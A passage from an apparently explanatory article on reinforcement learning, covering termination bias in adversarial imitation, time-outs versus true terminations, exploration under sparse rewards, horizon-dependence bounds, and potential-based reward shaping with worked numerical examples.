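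Either bias can look like successful imitation when it suits the task. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that always output 0.5, so the positive formula gave the same reward at every step. Hopper's episodes end when it falls, and this constant reward brought it to about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks quickly, the positive formula failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations.

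#### Giving the end a reward of its own

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by no longer assuming that termination is worth zero. They add an absorbing state, which follows the end of an episode and leads only to itself, and mark it with an extra input so that the discriminator can recognise it. The discriminator then learns a reward rₐ for this state as it does for any other. The last step of an episode is now worth its own reward plus γrₐ/(1 − γ). If the expert's episodes end at the goal, the learner continues to receive reward after ending there, so it no longer loses reward by finishing. With this change, the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

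Kostrikov and colleagues found that computing the absorbing state's value directly from a formula was much less stable than learning the value step by step. *LS-IQ* (2023), a later imitation method, does use the formula, with fixed rewards for the absorbing states of the expert and the learner.

Larger experiments support the diagnosis. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. In five of the tasks, episodes varied in length and longer ones generally meant better behaviour. On those five, the positive formula did much better than the alternatives when there was no absorbing state. This advantage disappeared when an absorbing state was added, so much of the formula's apparent success at imitation had come from its positive sign.

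*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tests that expose the bias. Each has three states. The learner can alternate between the first two until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. In EarlyTerm+ every reward is +1, so the learner should keep alternating. In EarlyTerm− every reward is −1, so it should end the episode as soon as it can. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. A third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. All three nominally ran the same algorithm, so a good score on only one kind of task is weak evidence that a program has learned to imitate.

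#### When episodes can end well or badly

A single absorbing state has a weakness when episodes can end in either success or failure. Jena and colleagues argue that when much of the return comes from the absorbing state, the learner may not distinguish an ending the expert would choose from a similar trace with a bad ending. In one of their gridworlds, the learner must open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red door is still closed. In another, reaching either the goal or lava ends the episode. Both their version of the absorbing-state method and the negative formula settled on inferior policies in such tasks.

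Jena and colleagues recommend the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative, and prove that with an ideal discriminator neither looping nor quitting early beats imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that when termination is worth zero, the learner may quit early under this reward, because early in training the discriminator easily identifies the learner's actions and most rewards are negative. Jena and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this stage. Their experiments also used only three random seeds and a reimplementation of the absorbing-state method with a different learning algorithm, so they don't show which remedy is better in general.

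If only success can end an episode, deliberately biasing the reward is a simpler solution. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a large robot model on manipulation tasks with a reward learned from demonstrations. They describe subtracting the maximum possible reward from every step, so that the reward is always negative and the robot gains nothing by hovering near completion. If dropping the object also ended the episode, the same shift could teach the robot to drop it to avoid further negative rewards.

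Human preferences may not determine the constant in a learned reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines programs that fit a function to people's choices between pieces of behaviour and then use it as a reward. Adding a constant to the function can leave its fit to the choices unchanged but change whether ending the episode is desirable. One solution is to add steps from a zero-reward absorbing state to the training data, which gives the learned function a fixed reference point.

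### Why a time-out is not a termination

The difference between a time-out and a termination matters to any learner that bootstraps, meaning that it uses its own value estimates to update other estimates. For a step with reward r that leads to state s′, the correct target for the update is

- r, if s′ is a terminal state
- r + γV(s′), otherwise, including at a time-out.

Suppose a cart balances its pole perfectly, with +1 per step and γ = 0.99, so that the true value is 100. The program wrongly treats a time-out after 500 steps as a termination, and the cart and pole look the same at every step. One target in 500 is then 1 instead of 1 + 0.99V, and the estimate settles where

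V = 1 + 0.99 × (499/500) × V

which gives about 83. With a limit of 50 steps it would be about 34. The mistake acts as an extra discount, and it makes a safe state look as if the pole might fall at any moment. With −1 per step the error has the opposite sign, and running out of time looks like an escape from further penalties.

Müller and Kudenko saw an escape of this kind in a gridworld with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 250 steps per episode. They had added a shaping term that, in some settings, gave a large reward for entering any terminal state, and they counted time-outs as terminal. Some runs got stuck moving in and out of a square where an earlier episode had timed out, and did not reliably find the goal.

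How a learner should treat a time limit depends on whether the limit is part of the task. Pardo and colleagues show this in a small grid with two goals, which give rewards of 50 and 20. Each move gives a reward of -1, staying put gives 0, and episodes last at most three steps. If the limit is part of the task, reaching it is a true termination, and the learner needs the time left as part of its state. It then learns to go to the nearest goal if there is time and to stay put otherwise. If the limit exists only to provide fresh starts, the learner should bootstrap at the time-out, and it then learns to head for the goal with the reward of 50. A learner that treats the time-out as termination but doesn't observe the time left always heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't arrive in time, which is wrong for both tasks.

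The same correction, bootstrapping at time-outs, also helped in simulated robots. With it, Pardo and colleagues' Hopper could hop for at least a million steps after training on episodes of only 200 steps. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained four-legged robots with a 20-second time limit that the critic couldn't observe. The correction raised their total reward by roughly 10 to 20%, although the robots could learn to walk without it.

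The mistake was common partly because Gym, a widely used library of test tasks, returned a single "done" signal for both kinds of ending. In July 2022 its maintainers checked the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and found that only one handled the difference correctly. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that the library now returns separate "terminated" and "truncated" signals, so that old code fails visibly instead of continuing with the wrong targets.

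A program can also make the reverse mistake of ignoring a real termination. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found this in contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a controller on the states its traces later visit, giving later states less weight. When a fall cuts a trace short, the standard method scales up the remaining weights until they sum to 1. With γ = 0.99, a trace that ends after 10 more steps should keep only 0.096 of the full weight, so the method inflates it about tenfold. Some robots trained this way reached the goal and immediately fell over or crashed. Li and colleagues restored the missing factor, so that a failure reduces the total weight but a time-out, which they counted as survival, does not. In nine of twelve simulated tasks, their robots spent clearly longer at the goal than before, and in the other three they spent at least about as long.

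## Why is an all-or-nothing success signal hard to learn from?

A reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else can describe a task exactly and still be very hard to learn from. Before the first success, every attempt has the same return, so the learner can't tell good attempts from bad ones and has to find the goal without guidance from the reward. After that, it has to work out which earlier states and actions lead towards the goal. If it uses a policy-gradient method, it also has to estimate how to change its policy from only a few successes. The difficulty of these problems grows at very different rates.

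### Finding the goal by chance

Suppose a learner acts at random in a corridor, and the goal is n moves from the start. Each state has one action that leads forward and one that leads back, except that the only move from the start is forward. Let dᵢ be the average number of steps the learner takes to get from position i to position i + 1. At the start, d₀ = 1. Further along, half of its actions take it forward and half take it back one position, which it then has to regain before trying again, so

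dᵢ = 1 + ½(dᵢ₋₁ + dᵢ)

This simplifies to dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ + 2. The values are 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the first n odd numbers add up to n². A corridor twice as long therefore takes four times as many steps.

Now suppose that every wrong action sends the learner back to the start. Let Eᵢ be the average number of steps from the start to position i. To reach position i + 1, the learner first has to reach position i and take one more action, and half the time it then has to begin the whole journey again:

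Eᵢ₊₁ = Eᵢ + 1 + ½Eᵢ₊₁

This gives Eᵢ₊₁ = 2Eᵢ + 2, and the average for n moves is 2^(n+1) − 2. Each extra move doubles the search.

Koenig (1997) analyses a similar reset corridor, and another that he calls quicksand, in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*. In quicksand, one action in three leads forward and the other two lead back. A mistake loses only one step, but mistakes are twice as likely as correct actions, so the search again takes exponential time.

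| Moves to the goal | Ordinary corridor | Quicksand | Reset corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 109 | 62 |
| 10 | 100 | 4,062 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 400 | 4,194,240 | 2,097,150 |

The reward is equally sparse in all three corridors, so sparseness alone doesn't make the search exponential. Koenig shows that tasks in which every action has its own reverse action, such as gridworlds and sliding-tile puzzles, are comparatively easy to search. The quicksand corridor isn't such a task, because it has two actions leading back for each one leading forward. Koenig knew of no real application that resembled his reset or quicksand corridors, but a robot that has to start over when it falls is in a situation similar to the reset corridor.

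A time limit can also make an ordinary corridor hard. When the goal is 20 moves away, random actions take 400 steps on average to reach it. If every episode ends after 40 steps and the agent goes back to the start, only about one episode in 345 reaches the goal, and the average rises to nearly 14,000 steps. An untrained policy's success rate per episode is easy to measure, and a later section covers how well it predicts success.

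### Why a step penalty speeds up the search

A learner can avoid searching at random. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, showed that a small change in the reward can turn an exponential search into a polynomial one. They studied Q-learning in deterministic worlds, with a learner that always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

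Suppose every entry in the value table starts at zero and only reaching the goal gives a reward. Until the learner reaches the goal, each update computes 0 + γ × 0, so every entry stays at zero. The table doesn't show what the learner has tried, so the learner has to break every tie at random and may need exponentially many steps to reach the goal. If it broke ties by a fixed rule instead, it could repeat the same loop forever.

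With a reward of −1 per step, the first try lowers an action's entry to −1, while the entries of untried actions stay at 0. The learner therefore chooses untried actions over tried ones. With a learning rate of 1 and no discount, it reaches the goal in the 10-move reset corridor after 90 steps, even if every tie goes to the wrong action. Random guessing takes 2,046 steps on average.

Koenig and Simmons proved that the step penalty limits the worst case to the order of n³ steps for n states, provided the number of available actions doesn't grow faster than n². No learner that starts without knowledge of the world can improve on that order in every case. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Exploration with and without a Map*, describe a corridor in which each state also has actions leading back to earlier states. Any learner without prior knowledge can need at least (n³ − n)/6 steps there, because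 it may try every backward action before the one that leads forward. A learner that remembers where each action leads can still be faster in some worlds. In one of their examples, it needs at most on the order of n² steps, while Q-learning can need on the order of n³.

The step penalty helps because it lowers the entries of tried actions below those of untried ones, even though it contains no information about where the goal is. Changing the starting values has the same effect. If the learner keeps the goal reward but starts every entry at 1, with γ = 0.95, the first try of an action lowers its entry to 0.95. Koenig proves that this learner and the one with the step penalty choose the same actions until they first reach the goal, if they break ties the same way.

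The benefit can also disappear if the starting values are too low. With a step penalty, γ = 0.95 and entries that start at −100, the first try raises an entry to −1 + 0.95 × (−100) = −96, so the learner then prefers actions it has already tried. For ordinary Q-learning, Koenig's proofs cover only deterministic worlds. He left open the case of random outcomes, where a few unlucky ones can make a good action look worse than it is.

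#### A test on a longer corridor

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, compared a penalty of −1 per step with a reward of 1 at the goal in an ordinary corridor of 60 states with γ = 0.95. The penalty led to faster learning, measured by the number of steps on which the learner's highest-valued action was the correct one. Combining the two did about as well as the penalty alone.

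Sowerby and colleagues relate learning speed to the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. Estimation errors can easily hide a small gap. The smallest gap in their corridor was about 0.0024 with the goal reward and 0.0485 with the step penalty. The second gap is 20 times the first, a factor of 1/(1 − γ), only because the returns are on a larger scale. A goal reward of 20 would give the same gap as the step penalty, but a learner whose value estimates all started at zero would still act at random until its first success. In this comparison, Koenig and Simmons' account therefore explains the slow start better than the action gap does.

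The action gap matters more when the reward guides the learner along the way. Sowerby and colleagues placed 19 subgoals in the corridor, one every three states. When each subgoal gave −0.7 and ordinary states gave −1, the learner was slower than with no subgoals. It was faster when the subgoal rewards rose towards the goal. They also tried rewards with a different value in every state. One with an action gap near zero did much worse than a carefully designed one, so a dense reward can make the right policy optimal and still be hard to learn from.

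### Passing the news back

One success isn't enough for Q-learning to learn the route, because its one-step update passes value back only one state at a time. If every episode goes straight to the goal, a corridor with 20 moves needs 20 successes before the first move has a positive Q-value.

That entry may be tiny. With a learning rate α, it is α^n γ^(n−1) after n successes. For 10 moves, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, this is about 0.0009, while the true value is 0.91. In a noiseless table, even 0.0009 ranks the correct action above one with an entry of zero. With random outcomes or an approximate value function, errors could easily hide a difference that small.

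In the reset corridor, the search for the first success takes about as many steps as all the later learning. With 10 moves, the first success takes 2,046 steps on average. The learner then knows the last move and has only nine to guess, then eight, and so on. The nine further successes take about 2,070 steps in total. In a world that is easy to search but has a long route to the goal, passing the value back can take more steps than the search.

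Once a learner has reached the goal, it can learn faster by updating each entry with rewards from many steps ahead, or by storing its experience and replaying it, so that one success changes many entries. Neither technique helps before the first success. Koenig points out that replay can't reduce the search time of a learner with zero starting values and a goal reward, because replaying steps with zero reward leaves every entry at zero. A later section describes hindsight relabelling, which avoids this problem by treating a state that a failed trace did reach as its goal.

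### Estimating a gradient from rare successes

REINFORCE avoids the slow backward spread because it applies the return of a whole trace to every action in it. Its main problem is noise. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, only successful traces change the policy.

Suppose the current policy succeeds with probability p and the learner runs N episodes. Each result is 0 or 1 with variance p(1 − p), so the observed success rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error, which is a standard formula in *Rare Event Simulation* (2015):

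relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np))

With N = 1,000 episodes, the relative error in the estimated success rate is about 3% at p = 0.5, 31% at p = 0.01 and 100% at p = 0.001. In that last case, reducing the error to 10% takes about 100,000 episodes. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) notes that when p is tiny, the most likely estimate is zero unless the sample is huge. At p = 0.001, a batch of 1,000 episodes contains no success 37% of the time, and a batch of 100 contains none 90% of the time.

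When every attempt in a batch fails, the batch gives no information about which actions help. The REINFORCE update is then exactly zero, and language-model training has the same problem when every answer in a group fails. A minimum-time reward with a time limit of H steps gives every failed trace a return of −H, so the update isn't zero. But because all failures have the same return, the updates average to zero and push the policy in random directions. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration* (2020) describes learning from sparse rewards as a random walk over a largely flat surface.

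Even a successful trace gives imprecise feedback, because training on it makes all its actions more likely, including useless ones that happened to come before the success. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how to assign credit when training language models, points out that spreading one final score over more decisions doesn't reveal which decision mattered. It adds that no general rule predicts the noise from the trace's length alone, because the noise also depends on the baseline, the distribution of traces and how the policy's actions are related.

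#### When the exact gradient is too small

Collecting more episodes reduces the noise, but the true gradient may still be tiny. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if the learner makes n correct choices in a row, each with probability q. The chance of success is q^n, and its derivative with respect to the probability of any one choice is q^(n−1). With n = 20 and q = 0.5, that derivative is about 0.000002. With q = 0.9 it is 0.135, roughly 70,000 times as large. Learning can therefore look stuck for a long time and then speed up suddenly.

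*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) describes a corridor of this kind in which the exact gradient shrinks exponentially with the corridor's length. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) shows more generally that if the chance of a positive reward is at most ε under every stochastic policy, the gradient approaches zero as ε does.

Better gradient estimates don't solve this problem. On the corridor from 2019, the plain policy-gradient method can need exponentially many updates even with exact gradients. *MADE* (2021) compared this method on the same corridor with versions that also encourage exploration. Rewarding the policy for moving away from regions it had already explored led quickly to the best policy, and appeared to work better than encouraging random actions. The goal reward stayed the same, so the improvement came from the change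 in exploration.

### How much does the length of the task matter?

In these examples, longer routes are harder to learn, which suggests that a distant reward is inherently hard to learn from. Theorists have tested this idea by asking how the number of episodes that the best possible learner needs grows with the horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. They normalise the problem so that rewards are never negative and total at most 1 per episode, which includes the case of a single reward of 1 at the goal.

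In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes needed must grow at least polynomially with H. Wang, Du and colleagues refuted this for problems with a finite table of states and actions in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). Their algorithm builds a set of candidate policies that must include a nearly optimal one, then reuses recorded steps to simulate many candidates instead of running each one. The number of episodes it needs grows only polynomially with log H, but it takes exponential computing time.

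*Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2020) presents an efficient algorithm with a much better bound. The algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried, which is the same optimism as in Koenig and Simmons' learner but in a form that works with random outcomes. When the required accuracy is high enough, the number of episodes it needs matches the minimum for contextual bandits, where each episode lasts only one step, up to logarithmic factors.

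Later work removed even the logarithmic dependence on H. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) was the first to do so with a polynomial-time algorithm. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then matched the bandit minimum in the long run, up to logarithmic factors that don't involve H.

The table below applies these bounds to a problem with S = 21 states and A = 2 actions, the same size as the 20-move reset corridor. The learner has to come within ε = 0.1 of the best possible return. The numbers leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they are only rough.

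| Result | Order of episodes needed | Example | Dependence on H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | S⁵A⁴/ε³ | 65 billion | Logarithmic |
| Zhang and colleagues | SA/ε² + S²A/ε | 13,000 | Logarithmic |
| *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* | S⁹A³/ε² | 600 trillion | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε | 3 trillion | None |
| Minimum for any learner | SA/ε² | 4,200 | None |

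For a problem of this size, removing the last logarithm matters only in theory. Zhang and colleagues' bound is the relevant one in practice, and it is far smaller even though it still contains log H.

In these results, the difficulty comes from undirected exploration and the number of states, not the delay before the reward. A learner that searches systematically doesn't need exponentially many episodes in the reset corridor. A longer corridor is still harder because it has more states to explore, but giving the learner more time in the same corridor barely increases the number of episodes it needs.

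The bounds count episodes, not steps, and a longer episode supplies more data. They also assume that the world follows the same rules at every step. If the rules can change from step to step, the learner has more to learn in a longer episode, so the bounds must depend somewhat on H. For a minimum-time reward, normalising the total also changes how large a given error is in steps. With H = 1,000, an error of 0.01 on the normalised scale is 10 steps.

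### What the theory leaves open for neural networks

Most current robots and language models learn with neural networks, to which the guarantees for tables don't apply. A robot that sees through a camera has so many possible states that a bound proportional to the number of states is useless. *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends the theory to problems that are linear in known features, which is still far from covering deep networks.

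Optimism about untried actions is also harder to maintain in a network than in a table. A table keeps a separate estimate for each action, but in a network, lowering the estimate for one action usually lowers it for similar ones, so an action can stop looking attractive before the learner has tried it. However, this sharing can also reduce how much the learner needs to explore. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies when a policy trained to reach nearby goals also becomes better at reaching distant ones.

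*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) analyses learners that use general function approximation, such as networks, and see only the total reward at the end of each episode. Its algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows with H³ and with how widely the visited states and actions vary between policies. The paper also constructs a problem with known transitions in which learning from the total takes exponentially many episodes in d, the dimension of the reward function. About d²/ε² episodes are enough if the learner sees the reward for each step. The problem has only two steps, so the difficulty comes from having to infer how each step contributed to the total, not from a long delay. A goal that the learner can recognise on arrival avoids this problem, because it is clear which state earned the reward.

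Networks often learn from random exploration despite the exponential worst case, and *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) offers an explanation. In many test tasks, a learner can estimate how well random behaviour does after each action, choose the action with the best estimate, and improve on the result with at most a few steps of planning. The number of samples needed then grows exponentially only with the effective horizon, roughly how far ahead the learner has to look, which is usually much shorter than the task.

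This method works well in the ordinary corridor, since random behaviour reaches the goal sooner from states closer to it. In the reset corridor with 20 moves, going forward also makes random behaviour more likely to succeed, but only about one in a million sequences of 20 random choices from the start reaches the goal, so the learner almost never sees evidence of this. Measuring the effective horizon exactly requires knowing which actions are optimal, which a designer facing a new task doesn't know in advance.

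## Which shaped rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

A designer often knows roughly which states are closer to the goal. A shaped reward gives the learner this knowledge before its first success, but it may change which policy is best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a form of shaping that does not change the best policy.

The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. Each move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

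F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the original one, where γ is the task's own discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies exactly as it was, whatever the potential. The potential can even be wrong about which states are promising. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) point out that Porteus had published a similar result in 1975.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

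Along a trace through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, and the same happens at every later state. After N steps, only two terms remain:

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the trace is endless, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). The controller's actions can't change this total because the start state is fixed before it acts.

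Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy in state s by Φ(s), and lowers every Q(s, a) by the same amount. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, points out that this keeps near-optimal policies near-optimal. Shaping also preserves the ranking of the policies that a particular neural network can represent, even if none of them is optimal.

Take a corridor in which the potential is minus the distance to the goal. A robot 100 steps away would earn these extra rewards:

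| Move | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, to distance 99 | +1 | +1.99 |
| Stand still | 0 | +1 |
| Back, to distance 101 | −1 | +0.01 |

Without discounting, the rewards for a step forward and a step back cancel. With γ = 0.99, a step forward from distance 100 earns 1.99 and the step back earns 0. Standing still for the same two steps earns 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99, so pacing back and forth earns no more than waiting.

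A shaped reward can give a robot +1 per step for standing still without changing the best policy. Over an endless trace, these rewards add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A robot that walks straight to the goal collects the same total in extra rewards, because the total is −Φ(s₀) = 100 in both cases. If the original reward is 1 on arrival, walking returns 100.37 and waiting returns 100. The difference of 0.37 is the same as without shaping, although errors in a learner's value estimates might hide this difference beside a return of 100.

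Parr (2024), in the lecture *Shaping*, mentions that practitioners sometimes leave out the discount and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Standing still then earns nothing. If the return is still discounted, however, the terms no longer cancel completely. They leave a reward of (1 − γ)Φ for every later state, discounted as usual from the first move onwards. In the corridor, that is a penalty of 0.01 times the distance at every step, so the shaping acts as a weak distance reward.

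### Is any other form safe?

Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any added reward without the potential-based form can make a suboptimal policy look best for some combination of dynamics and original reward. Potential-based rewards are therefore the only safe ones to add when the designer knows nothing about the dynamics or the original reward.

Suppose two routes of equal length lead from A to B, and the extra rewards on the upper route add up to 2 more than those on the lower one. If the lower route earns 1 more under the original reward, the shaping makes the upper route the better choice. Potential-based shaping can't reverse the choice this way, because its total depends only on the two endpoints and the number of steps. Similarly, a hiker's change in height between two points doesn't depend on the path. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes the analogy with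 physics precise by defining a form of calculus on graphs in which potential-based shaping is a gradient.

The example works only if both routes exist. According to *Reward Shaping*, Ng and colleagues' converse assumes that the transition dynamics are "complete", and Jenner and colleagues prove a similar result under weaker assumptions. In a particular environment, other rewards may also leave the best policy unchanged. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that such rewards exist in every non-trivial environment.

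*Occupancy Reward Shaping* (Venugopal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of this kind. Its method learns from recorded traces which states tend to follow each action, and rewards actions whose likely future states are close to the goal. On 13 simulated movement and manipulation tasks, it improved performance by an average factor of 2.2 over the same algorithm with a sparse reward. The proof that the best policy stays the same relies on assumptions about the dynamics, whether goals are reachable and how well the data cover the environment, none of which potential-based shaping needs.

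### Why terminal states need a potential of zero

If an episode ends after N steps, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) remains. It depends on where and when the episode ends, and therefore on the controller's actions.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which nonzero potentials at the goals change the best policy. From a state with a potential of 0, two actions each end the episode at a different goal. The first goal has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the returns are 1,000γ for the first goal and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the controller chooses the wrong goal for any γ above 10/99. At γ = 0.99, the returns are 990 and 109.9.

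Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. The last move then earns an extra reward of −Φ(s), which cancels the potential built up along the way. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no extra reward for the last move, but that leaves the potential of the state just before the end in the total reward, which can distort the choice in the same way.

Grześ also applies the rule to time-outs. A state where one trace runs out of time has a potential of zero on that occasion but can keep its usual potential in other traces. This is right for a learner that treats the time-out as the end of the task. If the learner bootstraps at the time-out, the state should keep its usual potential, because the value estimate already includes the extra rewards still to come. In the corridor, setting the potential to zero would give a robot at distance 100 an extra reward of 100 instead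 of 1 on its last recorded step, and the learner would then add the estimated future rewards to that.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping does the same thing to Q-learning as changing the initial table. One learner receives the extra rewards. The other doesn't, but each of its entries starts higher by Φ(s). After the same step, the first learner's error is

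r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second learner gets no extra reward, but its entry for the next state is higher by Φ(s′) and its entry for the current state is higher by Φ(s). Its error is therefore the same as the first learner's, and both tables change by the same amount. If the tables differ by exactly Φ before an update, they still differ by Φ afterwards, and by induction this holds after every later update.

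Since Φ(s) raises all of a state's entries equally, it doesn't change which action has the largest entry. Both learners therefore choose actions with the same probabilities under any rule that depends only on differences between entries, including the usual ways of adding random exploration. Wiewiora concludes that a designer with a table should set the starting values instead of shaping the reward. With continuous states, shaping may still be useful because it can add detail that the learner's representation leaves out.

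Starting values can change how soon a learner settles on the shortest path. Suppose a corridor takes ten moves to cross, each step gives −1, there is no discount, the learning rate is 1, and every tie goes to the wrong action. A learner whose table starts at zero takes 28 steps on its first journey. With minus the distance to the goal as the potential, the first journey also takes 28 steps, but the values of the forward moves are correct from the start and the learner has ruled out every backward move by the end, so all its later journeys take ten steps. The unshaped learner still has to correct its estimates, and on its third journey it moves backwards again because of a tie.

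Shaping helps REINFORCE less than it helps methods with a critic. If the potential is zero at the end of an episode, shaping changes the return from step t onwards by −Φ(sₜ). This is the same as subtracting a baseline, so the average update stays the same and shaping doesn't guide plain REINFORCE towards a goal it has never reached. A critic can use the extra rewards before the episode ends.

#### When a perfect potential fails

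How quickly an agent learns from a shaped reward can depend on its initial Q-values, even when the potential is the optimal value function V*, which seems ideal. With this potential, the best action in every state has a shaped value of exactly zero, and every worse action has a negative one. Müller and Kudenko tested it in a 25-by-25 gridworld. When all Q-values started at zero, the learner converged quickly but took longer to become stable. When they all started at 1 or at −1, it hadn't converged after 100,000 training steps.

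Values that start too high keep the learner exploring, and values that start too low can make it repeat poor actions. Wiewiora warns that a badly chosen potential can cause this repetition.

As a remedy, Müller and Kudenko shift the potential of every non-terminal state by b/(γ − 1), which adds b to the reward for every move except one into a terminal state. They choose b so that the first time the agent tries a move, the move's Q-value rises if it leads to a state with a clearly higher potential and falls otherwise. With a reward of −1 per step and Q-values that start at zero, b is 1, which cancels the step penalty.

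This shift doesn't change the best policy, unlike the constant shifts in an earlier section. The agent receives b/(1 − γ) for the move that ends the episode, which equals the discounted total of receiving b on every step forever. At γ = 0.99 and b = 1, it receives 100 for entering any terminal state, including a dead end. Müller and Kudenko warn that a learner may therefore spend its early training ending episodes in the wrong places. They demonstrated the shift in gridworlds and, with neural networks, in Cart Pole and Mountain Car.

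### How much exploration can a good guess save?

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, measure the benefit of a guess Ṽ(s) at the best return available from each state. They assume that

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

for every state and some β of at least 1. The guess may be too low, but by no more than a factor of β. They don't add it to the reward as a potential. Instead, they build it into UCBVI, an algorithm that estimates the transition probabilities from experience and adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions.

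They make two changes to UCBVI. They scale the bonus by the guessed value instead of the episode length, so that it shrinks sooner. They also cap the estimated value of each state at βṼ(s). Suppose the best return from a state is 60, and one of its actions leads to a region with a true value of 35 and a guessed value of 30. With β = 1.5, the cap is 45, so the learner soon stops taking that action and never has to explore what lies beyond it. With β = 2.5, the cap is 75, which is above 60 and so doesn't rule the region out.

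Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a maze where the robot starts in the middle and the goal is on one side. Without a guess, the robot has to explore nearly the whole maze, but a good guess lets it rule out the wrong half. The main term in their bound on the return lost during learning grows with the square root of the number of remaining states, rather than of all states.

In simulated mazes, the cap and the smaller bonus worked best together, and the cap usually contributed more. The benefit was large in a corridor with a long irrelevant branch and much smaller in one with no wrong direction to rule out. Setting β to 1.2 or 1.5 made little difference, but very large values slowed learning. The researchers made their guesses by distorting the true values, so the experiments show how much a good guess helps but don't test a way to find one.

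### Where potentials come from

Ng and colleagues estimated potentials by hand. In one of their gridworlds, each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Klassen explains that they therefore estimated the number of steps left by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8. More recent methods learn the potential.

In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) shape the reward with the learner's current value estimate, multiplied by a factor η. They prove that Q-learning with a table converges to the right policy if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. But on 40 Atari games they tried values from 0.5 to 10, and about 2 gave the best overall result. The method sped up training, but the proof doesn't explain why it worked at those values.

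*Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (Koprulu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier experience with a few demonstrations. From the earlier data, it learns how many steps it takes to reach nearby states, for example by pushing a puck up to 10 cm. The potential is then based on an estimate of how many steps it takes to reach the nearest useful point on a demonstration and follow it to the goal. The method still sped up learning when the demonstrations were poor or the dynamics had changed since the earlier data was collected. Goal states have a potential of 1, not 0, but this leaves the best policy unchanged when only success ends an episode, because the leftover term γ^N is then proportional to the discounted goal reward.

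A potential can also come from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) gave a small model a task description and pairs of images, and asked which image in each pair was closer to success. They fitted a score to the answers and used it as the potential, keeping it below the goal reward of 1 and setting it to zero in terminal states. On seven simulated robot tasks, 48% to 75% of the model's preferences were correct, while always choosing the same image would have scored 49.5%.

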